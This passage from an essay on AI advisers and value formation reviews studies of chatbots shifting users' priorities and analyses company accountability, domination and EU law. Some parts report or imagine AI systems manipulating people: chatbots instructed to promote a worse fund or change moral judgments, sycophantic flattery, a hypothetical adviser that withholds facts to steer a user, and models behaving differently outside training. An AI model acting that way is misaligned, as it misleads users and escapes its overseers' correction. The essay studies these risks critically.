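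Even varied advice can lean in one direction. In *Growth First, Care Second?*, Chen, Choi and colleagues (2026) collected 5,728 dilemmas from four Reddit advice forums about careers, friendship and the lives of men and women. Each dilemma had two options, such as moving to a city or staying in a small town. A language model named the main value behind each option, in this case fulfilment for the city and stability for the town. Two of the researchers checked 800 of these labels and accepted 92%.

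The procedure produced 2,288 different values, which Chen and colleagues sorted into four groups: exploration and growth, security and stability, achievement and impact, and benevolence and connection. They then had three models, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Gemini-2.5-Flash, choose between the two options in every dilemma. For each pair of groups, they calculated how often a model chose an option from one group over one from the other. A group's overall score was the average of its results against the other three groups.

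All three models consistently favoured exploration and growth over benevolence and connection in all four forums. About 92.5% of their choices stayed the same when the researchers reversed the order of the options, so the result doesn't come from picking whichever option came first. These are older models, however, and the researchers made them choose without explanation. In a conversation, a chatbot might present both sides and leave the decision to the user.

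If current advisers share this leaning, consulting several of them won't remove it, because the theorem on competing advisers helps only when their biases offset one another. In Mara's case, the leaning would favour travelling over the parish hall. Finding out whether it would also change what she values would require an experiment on people.

### Moving together without becoming alike

*Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026) reports such an experiment with 200 American adults. Each participant advised three strangers, one after another, about real dilemmas from Reddit that set personal interests against obligations to other people. One stranger had to choose between a better job in another city and staying with a partner who liked where they lived. Another wanted to become a personal trainer, while his stepfather wanted him to study law. The third had signed a lease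 two hours away from his family, who needed his rent money and his help with a younger sibling.

After writing each piece of advice, participants filled in part of a standard questionnaire about their own values. It describes people who care about various things, and participants rate how much they resemble each one, from 1 to 6. The questionnaire groups values into openness to change (OC), self-enhancement (SE), conservation (CO) and self-transcendence (ST). Rahman and colleagues combined them into a score for personal focus:

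(4·OC + 3·SE) / 7 − (5·CO + 5·ST) / 10

A positive score means someone gives more weight to her own interests and ambitions than to tradition, security and other people's welfare. The researchers divided the 57 descriptions into three sets to avoid asking anyone the same question twice. They had already tested these sets on another 100 people.

Participants received no help with the first and third dilemmas. For the second, 150 discussed the dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes, and the other 50 read a fixed, AI-written restatement of the considerations on each side. The chatbots had instructions to act as a "thinking partner", without recommending anything or arguing for any value.

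The conversations still shifted people's priorities. Compared with the group that only read, participants' personal focus rose by 0.43 points after they talked to ChatGPT, 0.38 after Claude and 0.31 after Gemini. These effects were moderate, at 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations. On average, participants gave slightly more weight to social values before the conversation and slightly more to personal values after it. Most of the change came from higher ratings for self-enhancement, while ratings for concern for others hardly fell. By the third dilemma, the difference from the group that only read had almost disappeared.

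But the participants did not detectably converge. In a *common shift*, many people's values move in the same direction, whether or not they become more alike. *Convergence* means that people's values, aims or outputs become more alike. The table shows the difference, using invented scores for personal focus.

| | Before | After a common shift of 0.4 | After convergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mara's mother | −1.0 | −0.6 | −0.65 |
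| The teacher | −0.6 | −0.2 | −0.45 |
| Mara | −0.2 | 0.2 | −0.25 |
| A friend | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.15 |
| **Average** | −0.3 | 0.1 | −0.3 |
| **Largest difference** | 1.6 | 1.6 | 0.8 |

After the common shift, the four people differ as much as before, so someone who measured only variety would miss that Mara now puts her own interests first. If the four converge instead, the friend and the mother have less to disagree about, even though the average hasn't moved.

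The written advice followed the first pattern. Participants reused words and ideas from their own conversation more than from another participant's conversation with the same chatbot about the same dilemma, but their advice did not become detectably more alike. They also did not come to rank their values more similarly. By the third dilemma, when the average shift had faded, chatbot users differed less from one another in how sharply they ranked some values above others than people who had only read the text. The researchers had not detected this difference straight after the conversations, and it arose partly because the people who had only read the text had become more varied. It may be a weak early sign of convergence. With only 50 people in each group, the experiment could also have missed modest convergence in the values themselves.

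Rahman and colleagues suggest that the shift reflects the values of the Western, educated and prosperous societies whose outlook AI systems tend to express. This fits the leaning towards growth that Chen and colleagues found, although self-enhancement is closer to their "achievement" than to their "exploration". The shift might also be due to extra time thinking, since people who talked to a chatbot spent almost four minutes longer on the dilemma than people who read the text. None of the participants discussed the dilemma with another person, so the experiment can't show whether a friend would have had the same effect.

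Even a short-lived shift can matter, because people often consult an adviser just before they decide. Suppose a population would split evenly over whether to take a job in another city, and each person's decision depended only on her score for personal focus. A shift of 0.45 standard deviations would lead about 67% to go instead of 50%. Their values might return to normal by the evening, but they would already have accepted the job. This is only an illustration, because Rahman and colleagues didn't measure whether the advice itself favoured the personal side, and the participants were deciding for strangers. Mara, who talked to her adviser for months about her own life, might respond more strongly or get used to it.

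The participants rated all three chatbots favourably, and those who rated a chatbot more highly did not reliably shift further, so the ratings were no use as a warning sign. Similarly, in Tilt, the feel of the conversations would have given Mara no reason to be suspicious.

### Assistants with a deliberate slant

Nobody had told those chatbots to move people's values in any direction. Rahman and colleagues describe an experiment by Teng and colleagues in which people chatted for five minutes with a chatbot instructed to change their moral judgments. Their judgments shifted and stayed different for two weeks, while neutral chats had no effect. Participants found the persuasive chatbot about as likeable and convincing as the neutral one.

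Rahman and colleagues also review experiments in which people wrote with an assistant that favoured one side of a debate. The participants' writing leaned towards that side, and so did the attitudes they reported afterwards. Most did not notice the influence, and warnings did not reduce it. The same suggestions changed attitudes more when they came from an interactive assistant than when they appeared as fixed text.

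Financial advice offers a clearer test because one answer can be plainly wrong. Evidence Investor's *When AI financial advice misleads by design* (2026) reports an experiment in which 3,700 people chose between two funds that tracked the same index, one of which paid more whatever happened. When a chatbot had instructions to promote the worse fund, the share who chose correctly fell from 64% to 34%. Telling people that the bank stood to gain from their answer made no difference.

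This suggests that disclosure may not be enough to protect Mara. A bare statement that someone has an interest in her choice may help her no more than the general warning that Koralus compared to a cookie notice. The participants could have compared the two funds to find the better one, but Mara has no similar way to check whether she will prefer the marsh to the parish hall.

The unintended shift towards personal focus faded within one session, while the intended change in moral judgments lasted for at least two weeks. This doesn't show that intention makes influence last, because the experiments also differ in other ways. One measured general priorities and the other measured judgments about particular cases, and it may be easier to remember a verdict than to maintain a mood. A more cautious explanation is that an adviser with a target conclusion selects arguments for it, and people can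 remember those arguments. If so, intention matters in practice because it changes the conversation, even if two identical conversations would affect Mara equally whatever the adviser intended.

No experiment described here followed people through months of conversation about their own aims. The experiments that measured effects over weeks studied brief persuasion, and those that studied ordinary, undirected advice covered less than an hour.

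### How many people ask

The effect on a population depends on how many people consult AI and how much weight they give it. Financial advice is one of the better-documented uses. Baldinger (2026), in *Generative AI and Retail Investment*, cites recent surveys in which between 54% and 70% of investors said they had used AI for investment information or financial decisions. The 54% figure comes from a survey of 836 British investors that the polling company Opinium published in July 2026.

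Young people also use AI for company. Common Sense Media, an organisation that studies children's use of media, estimated that 52% of American teenagers talked to AI companions at least a few times a month in 2025, according to Knox and colleagues. Direct questions about what to do are less common, and made up about 6% of the conversations that Anthropic studied.

These percentages measure how many people have asked a chatbot for advice, or how many conversations include such a request, so they don't correspond to the 5% weight in the model. Someone can ask a chatbot about her savings every week without ever changing her mind. The weight would have to come from studies that measure how much people change their views after asking.

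Market shares would also be an incomplete guide to concentration of influence, because they don't measure how similar the advice is. If five companies each advised a fifth of the population, but all five systems favoured personal advancement, the population would be under much the same pressure as if it had one adviser. Conversely, a single company could serve everyone with advice that differed a great deal from person to person, but it could also change all of that advice at once.

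### Reasons to be less worried

The shift that Rahman and colleagues measured faded quickly, and models have become more varied. People can also resist sameness when they care about it. A programmer who learns that there are hundreds of Ledgerlys will probably look for another name. If she only asks the same model for something less obvious, Collier's results suggest that she may get the same second choice as everyone else. She will do better to tell the model something specific about her project or choose the name herself.

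Few people who ask an AI adviser what to do with their lives will mention a biology teacher who loved tidal mud, as Mara does, and the more she says about herself, the less the advice she gets should resemble anyone else's. But this protects her more from becoming like other people than from shifting in the same direction as they do. The participants who talked to chatbots also each had their own conversations, which left traces in what they wrote, and their values still moved in the same direction.

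Chatbots can even make people less alike. Fortune (2026) reports on a Stanford-led study of sycophancy, the tendency of AI systems to flatter their users and agree with them. The researchers compared several companies' assistants with people on a Reddit advice forum, using questions such as whether it was all right to leave rubbish hanging from a branch in a public park, and found sycophancy across a wide range of conversations. If a chatbot encourages all its users to continue in the direction they were already going, they may grow more eccentric.

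In DeGroot's model, a chatbot that repeats a person's view to her adds to the weight she gives herself. If everyone gave half her attention to such a chatbot, views would spread at about half the speed. Differences would last longer, but sycophancy is a poor remedy for sameness because people would also be slower to learn from one another's mistakes. Knox and colleagues expect pressures toward both sycophancy and sameness, and doubt that the two will cancel out. This seems right, since people could become more stubborn about their private opinions while buying the same funds and reading the same books.

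Shared advice can be better than what people were doing before, which is the best reason for optimism. Baldinger studied how investors on an American platform changed their investments as they started to use an assistant based on ChatGPT and Gemini, introduced in November 2024. Using the assistant increased their investment in index funds relative to individual shares by 7.6 percentage points. The expected return they lost by investing in too few companies fell by 0.43 percentage points on average, and by 1.01 points for those who had been least diversified.

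These investors became more alike and better off. This is compatible with Koralus's worry about index funds, which concerns what might happen if a very large share of all investors did the same. Each person can have good reason to follow the advice even when everyone would be better off if a few people didn't. The same problem can arise with people's aims. A town may need somebody to restore the marsh and somebody to run the parish hall, and an adviser that considers only what suits each person may leave it with twelve people restoring the marsh and nobody running the hall.

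The gain could be largest for someone like Hanna, who has seen only one way to live. Suppose a country has ten settlements of equal size, each with a different way of life, and young people in all of them start to consult the same adviser. It describes an eleventh way of life, and half of the people in each settlement adopt it. By the ecologists' measure, the variety within each settlement doubles from 1 to 2, but the variety of the whole country falls from 10 to about 6.3 because half of its people now live the same way. Mill would have seen something to regret in that, but it would be hard to ask Hanna to stay ignorant of other lives so that outsiders could enjoy the variety. If everyone eventually followed the adviser, though, both numbers would fall to 1, and Hanna's grandchildren would also grow up seeing only one way to live.

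## Who the designing agent is and who answers for its influence

So far, Mara's adviser has been a single agent that picks an aim and leads her to it. In practice, several parties help to produce what an AI adviser says, and the adviser she talks to may not have chosen the aim. If she comes to regret the marsh, it matters which of them she can hold to account.

### Company, business, model and data

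Suppose Mara got her adviser from a wealth manager, which offers it to clients who have recently sold a business. The wealth manager didn't build the model behind the adviser, but pays an AI company to use it.

The AI company writes general rules for the model and trains it to follow them. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that OpenAI sets the boundaries, businesses that build on its models direct their own applications within them, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by both. The wealth manager can therefore give the model standing instructions that Mara never sees. The model writes the replies and is the only participant that has information about her mother and the mud. The AI company trained it on text that many people wrote for their own reasons, and on ratings from people the company paid to compare answers.

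| | Contribution | How it could come to favour the marsh for Mara | Can she challenge it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AI company** | Rules and training | It trains the model to promote such projects | Yes, by complaining |
| **Wealth manager** | Standing instructions | It tells the model to promote them | Only if she suspects the instructions exist |
| **Model** | The conversation | It settles on the marsh while talking to her | Yes, but it may not give the real reason |
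| **Writers and raters** | The data | Their tastes add up to a leaning | No |

The designing agent could be the wealth manager, the company or the model, but not the writers or raters, who have never heard of Mara.

How far the model's choices are really the company's depends on the training. Joe Carlsmith, who helped write Anthropic's constitution for Claude, described two approaches in a talk at Yale Law School in March 2026. A company can train a model to treat such a document as law, so that it does whatever the text requires and would act differently if the text changed. Or it can use the document to form the model's character, as Anthropic tries to do, so that the model is honest because it values honesty. Carlsmith compares this to bringing up a child, who may keep her mother's values even if her mother later changes her mind. If Mara's adviser treats the document as law, its advice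 follows fairly directly from what the document's authors wanted. If it has a character of its own, the company is more like a parent, with less control over what the adviser later wants.

Anthropic's influence on Claude's character is partly indirect, because Claude helps produce the training data, using the constitution as guidance. Carlsmith says that "ethical", as used in the constitution's instructions to Claude, in some sense means whatever Claude takes it to mean.

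A plan can also exist without any one party knowing all of it. The wealth manager might ask for advice that keeps clients committed to something for the long term, because settled clients leave their money where it is. The company might have trained the model to be warm and persistent. The model might then pick the marsh as the thing most likely to hold Mara's interest. Together they would have chosen an aim and led her to it, much as a firm can carry out a plan that no employee could fully describe. Sharing the work need not reduce any party's blame, since on Blomberg's account more than one party can be fully blameworthy for the same act.

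### Many authors and one set of weights

Some social scientists think it is a mistake to look for an agent in the model. In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) compare large models to writing, libraries, markets and bureaucracies, which all let people use what others know. A market price summarises the knowledge of countless buyers and sellers, leaving out most of the detail, and a model does something similar with text. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is dealing indirectly with thousands of earlier applicants. People picture the chatbot as a person because stories have long passed on information through invented characters such as Peter Rabbit.

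On this view, many people contributed to the replies Mara gets from her adviser, including volunteers who wrote about their winters on the mud, novelists who sent their heroes travelling and parishioners who complained about the heating. *AI as Social Technology*, a later paper that develops the same view, adds that someone with access to the model and its training text can trace an answer back to particular sources and their authors. This view helps the defender of Mara's adviser, because if the adviser is culture in a new form, the contrast between culture and an adviser seems to disappear.

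The comparison explains well where a leaning like Tilt's could come from, but it is less convincing about plurality. A model's *weights* are the numbers, fixed in training, that determine how it responds, and a single set of weights can answer millions of people. However many people wrote the original text, training combined their views before Mara asked her question. Suppose 60% of those who wrote about life after work recommended the outdoors and 40% recommended community projects. If Mara met five of them at random, she would have a 92% chance of meeting at least one who recommended community projects. An adviser that always passed on the most common recommendation would never mention them.

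Real models are not that extreme, but Farrell and colleagues expect a weaker version of the problem. Models work best in situations that are common in their training data and worst in rare or new ones, which may make culture more uniform. Farrell and colleagues suggest building several models with different perspectives and having them debate, which would restore some of the conflict that a single set of weights removes.

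The authors in the crowd also can't respond to how their writing is used. If one of the volunteers gives up on marshes and writes a bitter article about it, people who know her will hear of it that week. A language model may take much longer to reflect the change, because according to *AI as Social Technology*, the most advanced models are so expensive to train that companies update them only at long intervals. An adviser that searches the web might find the article sooner. Even then, the volunteer has no way of knowing that her old enthusiasm is helping to persuade Mara.

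A model also has a company in charge of it, which can retrain it and alter millions of conversations at once, while nobody can change a language or a folk tradition overnight. Carlsmith distinguishes the goals that users give a model, which vary between conversations, from the goals that are part of its character, which operate in every copy. Mara's request for help in saving the marsh affects only her own adviser, whereas a devotion to marshes instilled by training would be present in everyone's.

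Farrell and colleagues may well be right that models are cultural technologies, but people can still use a technology that has no intentions for their own purposes. A newspaper's letters page contains the views of many readers, but an editor chooses which letters to print. Farrell and colleagues also warn that a few companies own the models, though they are mainly concerned with who will profit.

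### A published promise not to steer

At least one of those companies has publicly rejected the kind of plan that Mara's adviser has. In the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, a public description of how it wants its models to behave, OpenAI (2025) states that the goal of an assistant is "to assist humanity, not to shape it". It forbids the assistant to steer users in pursuit of an agenda of its own, including by selective emphasis or by concealing relevant facts.

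In one of its examples, which is close to Mara's question, a user isn't sure she still likes her boyfriend and asks whether to break up with him. OpenAI approves a reply that leaves the decision to her and asks when her feelings started to change, and rejects one that tells her the relationship is over. An adviser that followed this example would help Mara think about what to do with her life but would not choose the marsh for her.

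If OpenAI means this and its model complies, nobody at the company has an effective intention about her aims. The model may still influence her aims, and OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) gives several reasons why its models don't fully follow the rules. Training can lag behind the latest version of the rules, can accidentally teach something they forbid, and can't cover every situation. A model may also behave well in training for the wrong reasons and behave differently elsewhere. For example, it might learn to end its answers with "only you can decide" without learning to be even-handed in the rest of the answer.

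A rule against having an agenda also doesn't rule out a leaning, because the adviser in Tilt has a leaning but no agenda. The chatbots that shifted people's values towards personal goals had instructions not to recommend anything. Even a balanced assistant needs a standard for how much attention to give each view. OpenAI wants its assistant to do this in proportion to how widely people accept the view and how good the evidence for it is. This works well for questions about vaccines, but for ways of life it would give the most space to those that are already popular.

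Businesses can override some of the rules. In another of OpenAI's examples, a developer instructs the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action, and the model does so when a user asks what it believes. OpenAI acknowledges that the user may not know about the instruction. For its own product, ChatGPT, OpenAI has promised never to use hidden instructions to deliberately compromise objectivity. Mara would therefore have more protection using ChatGPT directly than using a wealth manager's product built on the same model.

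The company also has some views about how people should live. In one Model Spec example, a user says he may stop talking to all his friends, and the approved reply suggests telling them how he feels or talking to someone else he trusts. Few people would object to that, and it resembles most cultural correction, which discourages some ways of living without choosing among the others. But the company still wants its users to keep their friends, so "not to shape" overstates its restraint.

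OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published in October 2026, reorganised the rules around five values, including human agency. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a warning that a model that "privately decides" what someone really wants may become paternalistic. The model may point out consequences a user has overlooked, but it must not treat its prediction of what she will eventually choose as a choice she has already made.

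This describes what is wrong with the adviser in Design, but it would be hard to enforce against the adviser that keeps correcting Mara. The passage allows a model to mention overlooked consequences, and the adviser's remark about her last long trip raised one. Its fault is that it has a reply ready for every alternative, which one conversation can't reveal. Someone would have to run many conversations in which the user leaned different ways, and check whether the adviser always found a reason to go back to the same place.

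### The kindly master

Even if the company keeps every one of these promises, the philosopher Philip Pettit gives a reason to be uneasy. In *Republicanism* (1997), he considers a slave whose kindly master never interferes with him. Pettit thinks freedom requires more than the absence of interference, and that this slave is unfree because he does what he likes only for as long as the master lets him. The master might become angry or run short of money, so the slave has good reason to watch the master's moods and try to please him.

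Pettit calls this relationship *domination*. One party dominates another to the extent that it

1. has the capacity to interfere
2. on an arbitrary basis
3. in certain choices that the other is in a position to make.

Interference includes manipulation as well as force and threats. It involves domination only if the power behind it is arbitrary, meaning that nothing compels the person who holds it to respect the interests and opinions of those it affects. In a later book, *On the People's Terms* (2012), Pettit imagines someone who hands over the key to his drinks cupboard with instructions to return it only at a day's notice. If he asks for the key that evening, whoever refuses to return it interferes with him, but is following his instructions.

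The company behind a benevolent adviser is in some ways like the kindly master. It could retrain the adviser next month to favour whatever suited the company, and Mara, who confides in the adviser every day, might not notice. The company has the same power in Tilt as in Design, because that power depends on what the company could do, not on what anyone there now wants. The case of Frankfurt's neuroscientist, who stands ready but never steps in, suggested that unused power doesn't make a person's aim any less her own, but Pettit's account explains why she might still object to living under that power.

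The company is only partly like a slave's master. A master can have a slave whipped, while the company can only change what Mara reads, and she may not believe it. Giving her honest reasons isn't interference in Pettit's sense. How much the company dominates her therefore depends on how well its adviser could manipulate her if it tried.

Unlike a slave, Mara can also leave. In *A General Theory of Domination and Justice* (2010), the political theorist Frank Lovett argues that domination requires dependence, which he measures by how much a person would lose by leaving. Mara could cancel her subscription this afternoon. A master whose slaves could all leave at any time would have little power over them and would have to treat them much better. OpenAI relies on a similar argument when it gives businesses wide latitude, since it expects businesses that restrict users too much to lose out in an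 open market.

Leaving an adviser protects people best against faults they can see. A user who finds her adviser rude will try another, but people seldom notice when a conversation has changed their priorities. Users also have few alternatives. Carlsmith welcomes the idea that people could choose among companies with different constitutions, but counts only three or four leading companies, because building such models takes so much capital. Someone who switches between them is still subject to the same kind of power, held by a different company. Leaving also helps Mara most if she does it before she has come to love the marsh, and the same is true of consulting a second adviser.

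Another reply is that social structures dominate people too. Pettit resists this because he thinks only agents can dominate, whether individuals, companies or groups. A system can leave people poor or make them easy to dominate, but they can't be subject to its will because it has none. By contrast, William Clare Roberts, in *Marx's Inferno* (2017), reads Marx as arguing that the market dominates both workers and employers, although nobody directs it. *AI as Social Technology* makes a related observation about markets and bureaucracies, which have no intentions but can seem monstrous to people disadvantaged by the power relations they create.

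The two sides often needn't disagree about much. A nineteenth-century wife was subject to her husband's will, but law, wages and custom gave him that power. Hanna's elders have power over her partly because her settlement has no bus. If structures can dominate people, then culture is more dangerous than its defenders admit. That doesn't make the adviser safer, and someone like Hanna could be subject to both. The remedies differ, though, because a company can publish its changes or let an outsider inspect them, while a custom changes only when many people stop following it.

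Some ordinary measures would reduce the company's power over Mara, even if the company became no kinder. It could tell her before it changes the adviser, let her keep the old version for a while, and let her take her fifteen years of notes to a rival.

### What it takes to answer for an influence

Pettit's remedy for domination is to put power under the control of the people it affects, and accountability is part of that. Accountability has four parts: being identifiable, giving reasons, accepting correction and offering redress. A company can do well on one and badly on another.

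The company is easy to identify, since its name is on the product or at least in the contract. It is harder to find out who inside the company made a particular decision. OpenAI reports that dozens of people have contributed text to its Model Spec and that a broad group from different departments approves the final version. One person's enthusiasm for marshes is therefore unlikely to get into the document, but no particular person is its author. The wealth manager is harder to identify, because Mara may think she is talking to a neutral machine.

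Published rules help with giving reasons because, as OpenAI and Carlsmith both point out, they let people tell whether a model's behavior is intended or a mistake. If the rules forbid steering and Mara's adviser steers her, she can complain that it is faulty, and the company can't reply that it intended the steering. But the rules are only part of what shapes a model. Carlsmith acknowledges that much of the training data and some of the methods are secret, and that the constitution often leaves decisions to Claude's judgment without indicating what that judgment will be. The company could therefore explain its policy to Mara and still be unable to explain why the adviser recommended the marsh. The adviser would give her reasons if she asked, but these might be arguments for the marsh rather than an account of what led it to recommend one. Her mother might do no better at explaining why she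 had always praised the parish.

A single adviser's greatest advantage is that its mistakes are easier to correct. If it has been telling people that marsh work is good for a bad back, the company that runs it can correct the advice for everyone. No one can do that for a culture, where the same mistake might survive in one village for decades after a neighboring village has dropped it.

This advantage comes with a risk. Suppose any source has a 1% chance of making this mistake. Among a hundred independent teachers with equal numbers of pupils, one will make it on average, and the chance that more than five do is less than one in a thousand. With one adviser, there is a 99% chance that nobody hears the mistake and a 1% chance that everybody does. The average number of people misled is the same. But when one teacher in a hundred is wrong, the other ninety-nine and their pupils can notice, whereas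 if everyone learned the same thing, there may be nobody to object. Carlsmith gives a similar reason for not wanting every AI to have the same values, even good ones, since systems that differ are less likely to fail together.

The best thing about a culture in which nobody answers for the whole is that people can correct it without anyone's permission, by arguing, mocking, setting a different example or leaving. Mara can tell her friends that the films that made her restless are nonsense, and her friends can tell theirs. To correct an adviser, people need the company to agree that something is wrong.

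OpenAI may also have a choice about what to correct. When training teaches a model something that conflicts with the Model Spec, the company treats the conflict as a serious bug and fixes it by changing either the model's behaviour or the Spec. It may have good reasons to change the Spec, since experience can show that a rule was bad. But a company that can change a standard it has failed to meet is only partly accountable under that standard. Publishing each change helps, because outsiders can then object. Mowshowitz, for example, compared the new version with the old one and complained that OpenAI had removed the instructions to love humanity and be curious.

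Redress is the weakest part for everyone. If Mara spends ten years on a marsh where she would have been happier in the parish hall, nobody can give her the years back. If the adviser lied to her about the survey, she might have a claim for the money she spent, but not for having become a different person from the one she might have been. Her mother couldn't compensate her for that either. Because redress is so hard, it is more important to be able to find and correct the influence early.

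### What European law forbids

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, bans some kinds of influence outright. Article 5 applies to anyone who sells, supplies or uses an AI system in the Union, and forbids a system to influence people in a way that meets all of these conditions:

1. It uses subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
2. Its objective or its effect is to distort people's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
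3. They therefore make a decision that they would not otherwise have made.
4. The decision causes significant harm to them or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

An effect is enough to meet the second condition, even if nobody aimed for it. According to the Act's preamble, the company need not have intended any harm, though it may not be possible to infer an intention to distort someone's behaviour when the cause lay outside the system and beyond the company's control. Lukes similarly distinguished harm that a company could have discovered from harm that it could not.

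The effect clause covers less than it seems to, because the first condition still requires a manipulative technique. The European Commission's guidelines of February 2025 account for systems that learn such techniques in training without anyone intending it. The adviser in Tilt, however, doesn't use any technique. It answers Mara's questions with a slight preference for the outdoors, which probably isn't enough to meet the condition.

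The adviser in Design might meet the first condition if it hid its plan and chose its facts to fit. But Mara is delighted with her marsh, so she has suffered no significant harm and the ban wouldn't apply. European law is therefore closer to Lukes, who thinks power has to damage a person's interests, than to Garnett or Pettit, who object to subjection even when it benefits the person. There are sensible reasons to require harm. A court can assess lost savings or a broken leg more easily than it can decide whether an aim is a person's own, and a ban on all harmless influence would cover most teachers.

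The ban has applied since 2 February 2025. Since August of that year, breaking it has carried a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A fine would not compensate Mara, so she would have to seek compensation under other laws.

### Approval from the people an adviser has formed

Mara and most other users approve of the adviser, but their approval may be a product of its influence, because it helped to form the values by which they judge it. If a company answers all these worries by pointing out that its users are happy, its defence may therefore be circular, like the defence of production that Galbraith attacked.

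Bernard Williams's *In the Beginning Was the Deed* (2005) defends a similar principle about political power: people's acceptance of a justification doesn't count if the coercive power in question produced that acceptance. An adviser doesn't coerce anyone, so the principle doesn't apply to it directly, but by the same reasoning, people's approval of an adviser doesn't count in its favor if its influence produced that approval. The approval isn't evidence against the adviser either, since a good teacher's pupils also come to value what she taught them and approve of her for it. Good and bad influence can both produce satisfied people, so we can't tell from their satisfaction which kind it was.

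Culture has the same problem of circularity. Mara judges her upbringing by standards she got from it, and members of a society will usually say its customs are good. Hanna can't get an independent opinion at all, since everyone she could consult learned from the same elders. If circularity alone discredited an influence, it would discredit every culture.

The important question is whether anyone is outside a given influence. In a varied culture many people are, at least in part. A woman from a family of atheists can tell Mara what the parish looks like from outside, and Mara's friends can criticise the teacher because he never taught them. All of them have been influenced, but not all by the same source. An adviser used by a tenth of the population leaves many outside critics, but one used by almost everybody leaves few. If half of all adults use it, a panel of twelve chosen at random will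 almost certainly include some who don't. If 95% use it, there is a 54% chance that all twelve will be users. Even the people who don't use it will have friends who do, and may be influenced through them.

Other checks need no outsiders. Someone can write down what she hopes to get from an adviser before she starts, then compare it with what she got. This works badly for Mara, who didn't know what she wanted, but she could have written down how she wanted to decide. Another check is to tell people exactly how the influence worked and ask whether they still approve. If Mara learned that her adviser had settled on the marsh in the third week and withheld the worst about the winter, she might feel differently about the adviser's influence. But by the second year she might be too attached to the marsh to care, so it would be better to tell her in the fourth week.

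### Who should write the rules

Circularity also complicates the dispute over who should decide how AI advisers behave. At present, their makers decide. Carlsmith says that a very small number of people write the documents that set out this behavior, with input from others in their companies, and that Anthropic makes these decisions fairly informally. He says Anthropic may need a more formal process as the documents matter more. He also calls it unacceptable to make such consequential choices so quickly on evidence that is thin and often not public.

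One alternative is to ask the public. By February 2025, OpenAI had run pilot studies in which around 1,000 people reviewed its models' behaviour and proposed rules, though it admitted that they didn't yet represent a broad range of views. More participants wouldn't necessarily produce agreement. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) analysed what 1,500 English-speaking online workers in 75 countries wrote when a survey asked how an AI should behave. Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49%, and most other values were each requested by fewer than a quarter. Those who wanted truthfulness often meant different things by it. Some wanted claims with sources, some expert opinion, and some unpopular views. Respondents openly disagreed about how human an AI should seem and how strict its safeguards should be.

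Classifying such answers takes judgment, and two researchers working independently agreed only moderately. The answers were also short, about 40 words, and many people might answer differently after more thought. Still, the study makes it hard to believe that one document could express what everyone wants. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale object in particular to a common training method that averages people's preferences into a single model. The method records which of two answers someone preferred but not why, and the majority's preferences can override everyone else's. Both writers compare this to social media companies, which presented themselves as neutral while deciding what billions of people would see.

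Carlsmith would give elected governments a larger role, because he trusts the ordinary democratic process more than a focus group or a panel of experts. He recognises that American voters can't speak for users in other countries. When someone in the audience suggested that governments should run AI, as the United States runs its space programme, he answered that a government with sole control of it could become tyrannical. He wants power over AI to stay divided. Mill took much the same view of schools, and the effect of China's politics textbooks suggests that Mill was right to worry.

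OpenAI doesn't want its models to pursue the good of humanity on their own initiative, because a company that trained them to follow only the instructions it considered good for society would be deciding what is moral for everyone. It prefers to let users and businesses direct the models within fixed limits. But someone still has to set those limits and the defaults, and most people will never change the defaults.

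We can reduce the disagreement by separating rules about an adviser's method from rules about which lives it recommends. Rules about method might require an adviser to disclose hidden instructions or mention the drawbacks of what it recommends. People who want very different lives can all have reason to support such rules, and a parliament could reasonably impose them. It would have less justification for imposing rules about which lives to recommend, because a majority that preferred marshes would have no better claim than a company to choose Mara's aim. Some rules are a little of both, such as one requiring an adviser to encourage people to keep their friends. But the distinction would still let voters decide how advisers may influence people without deciding what people should live for.
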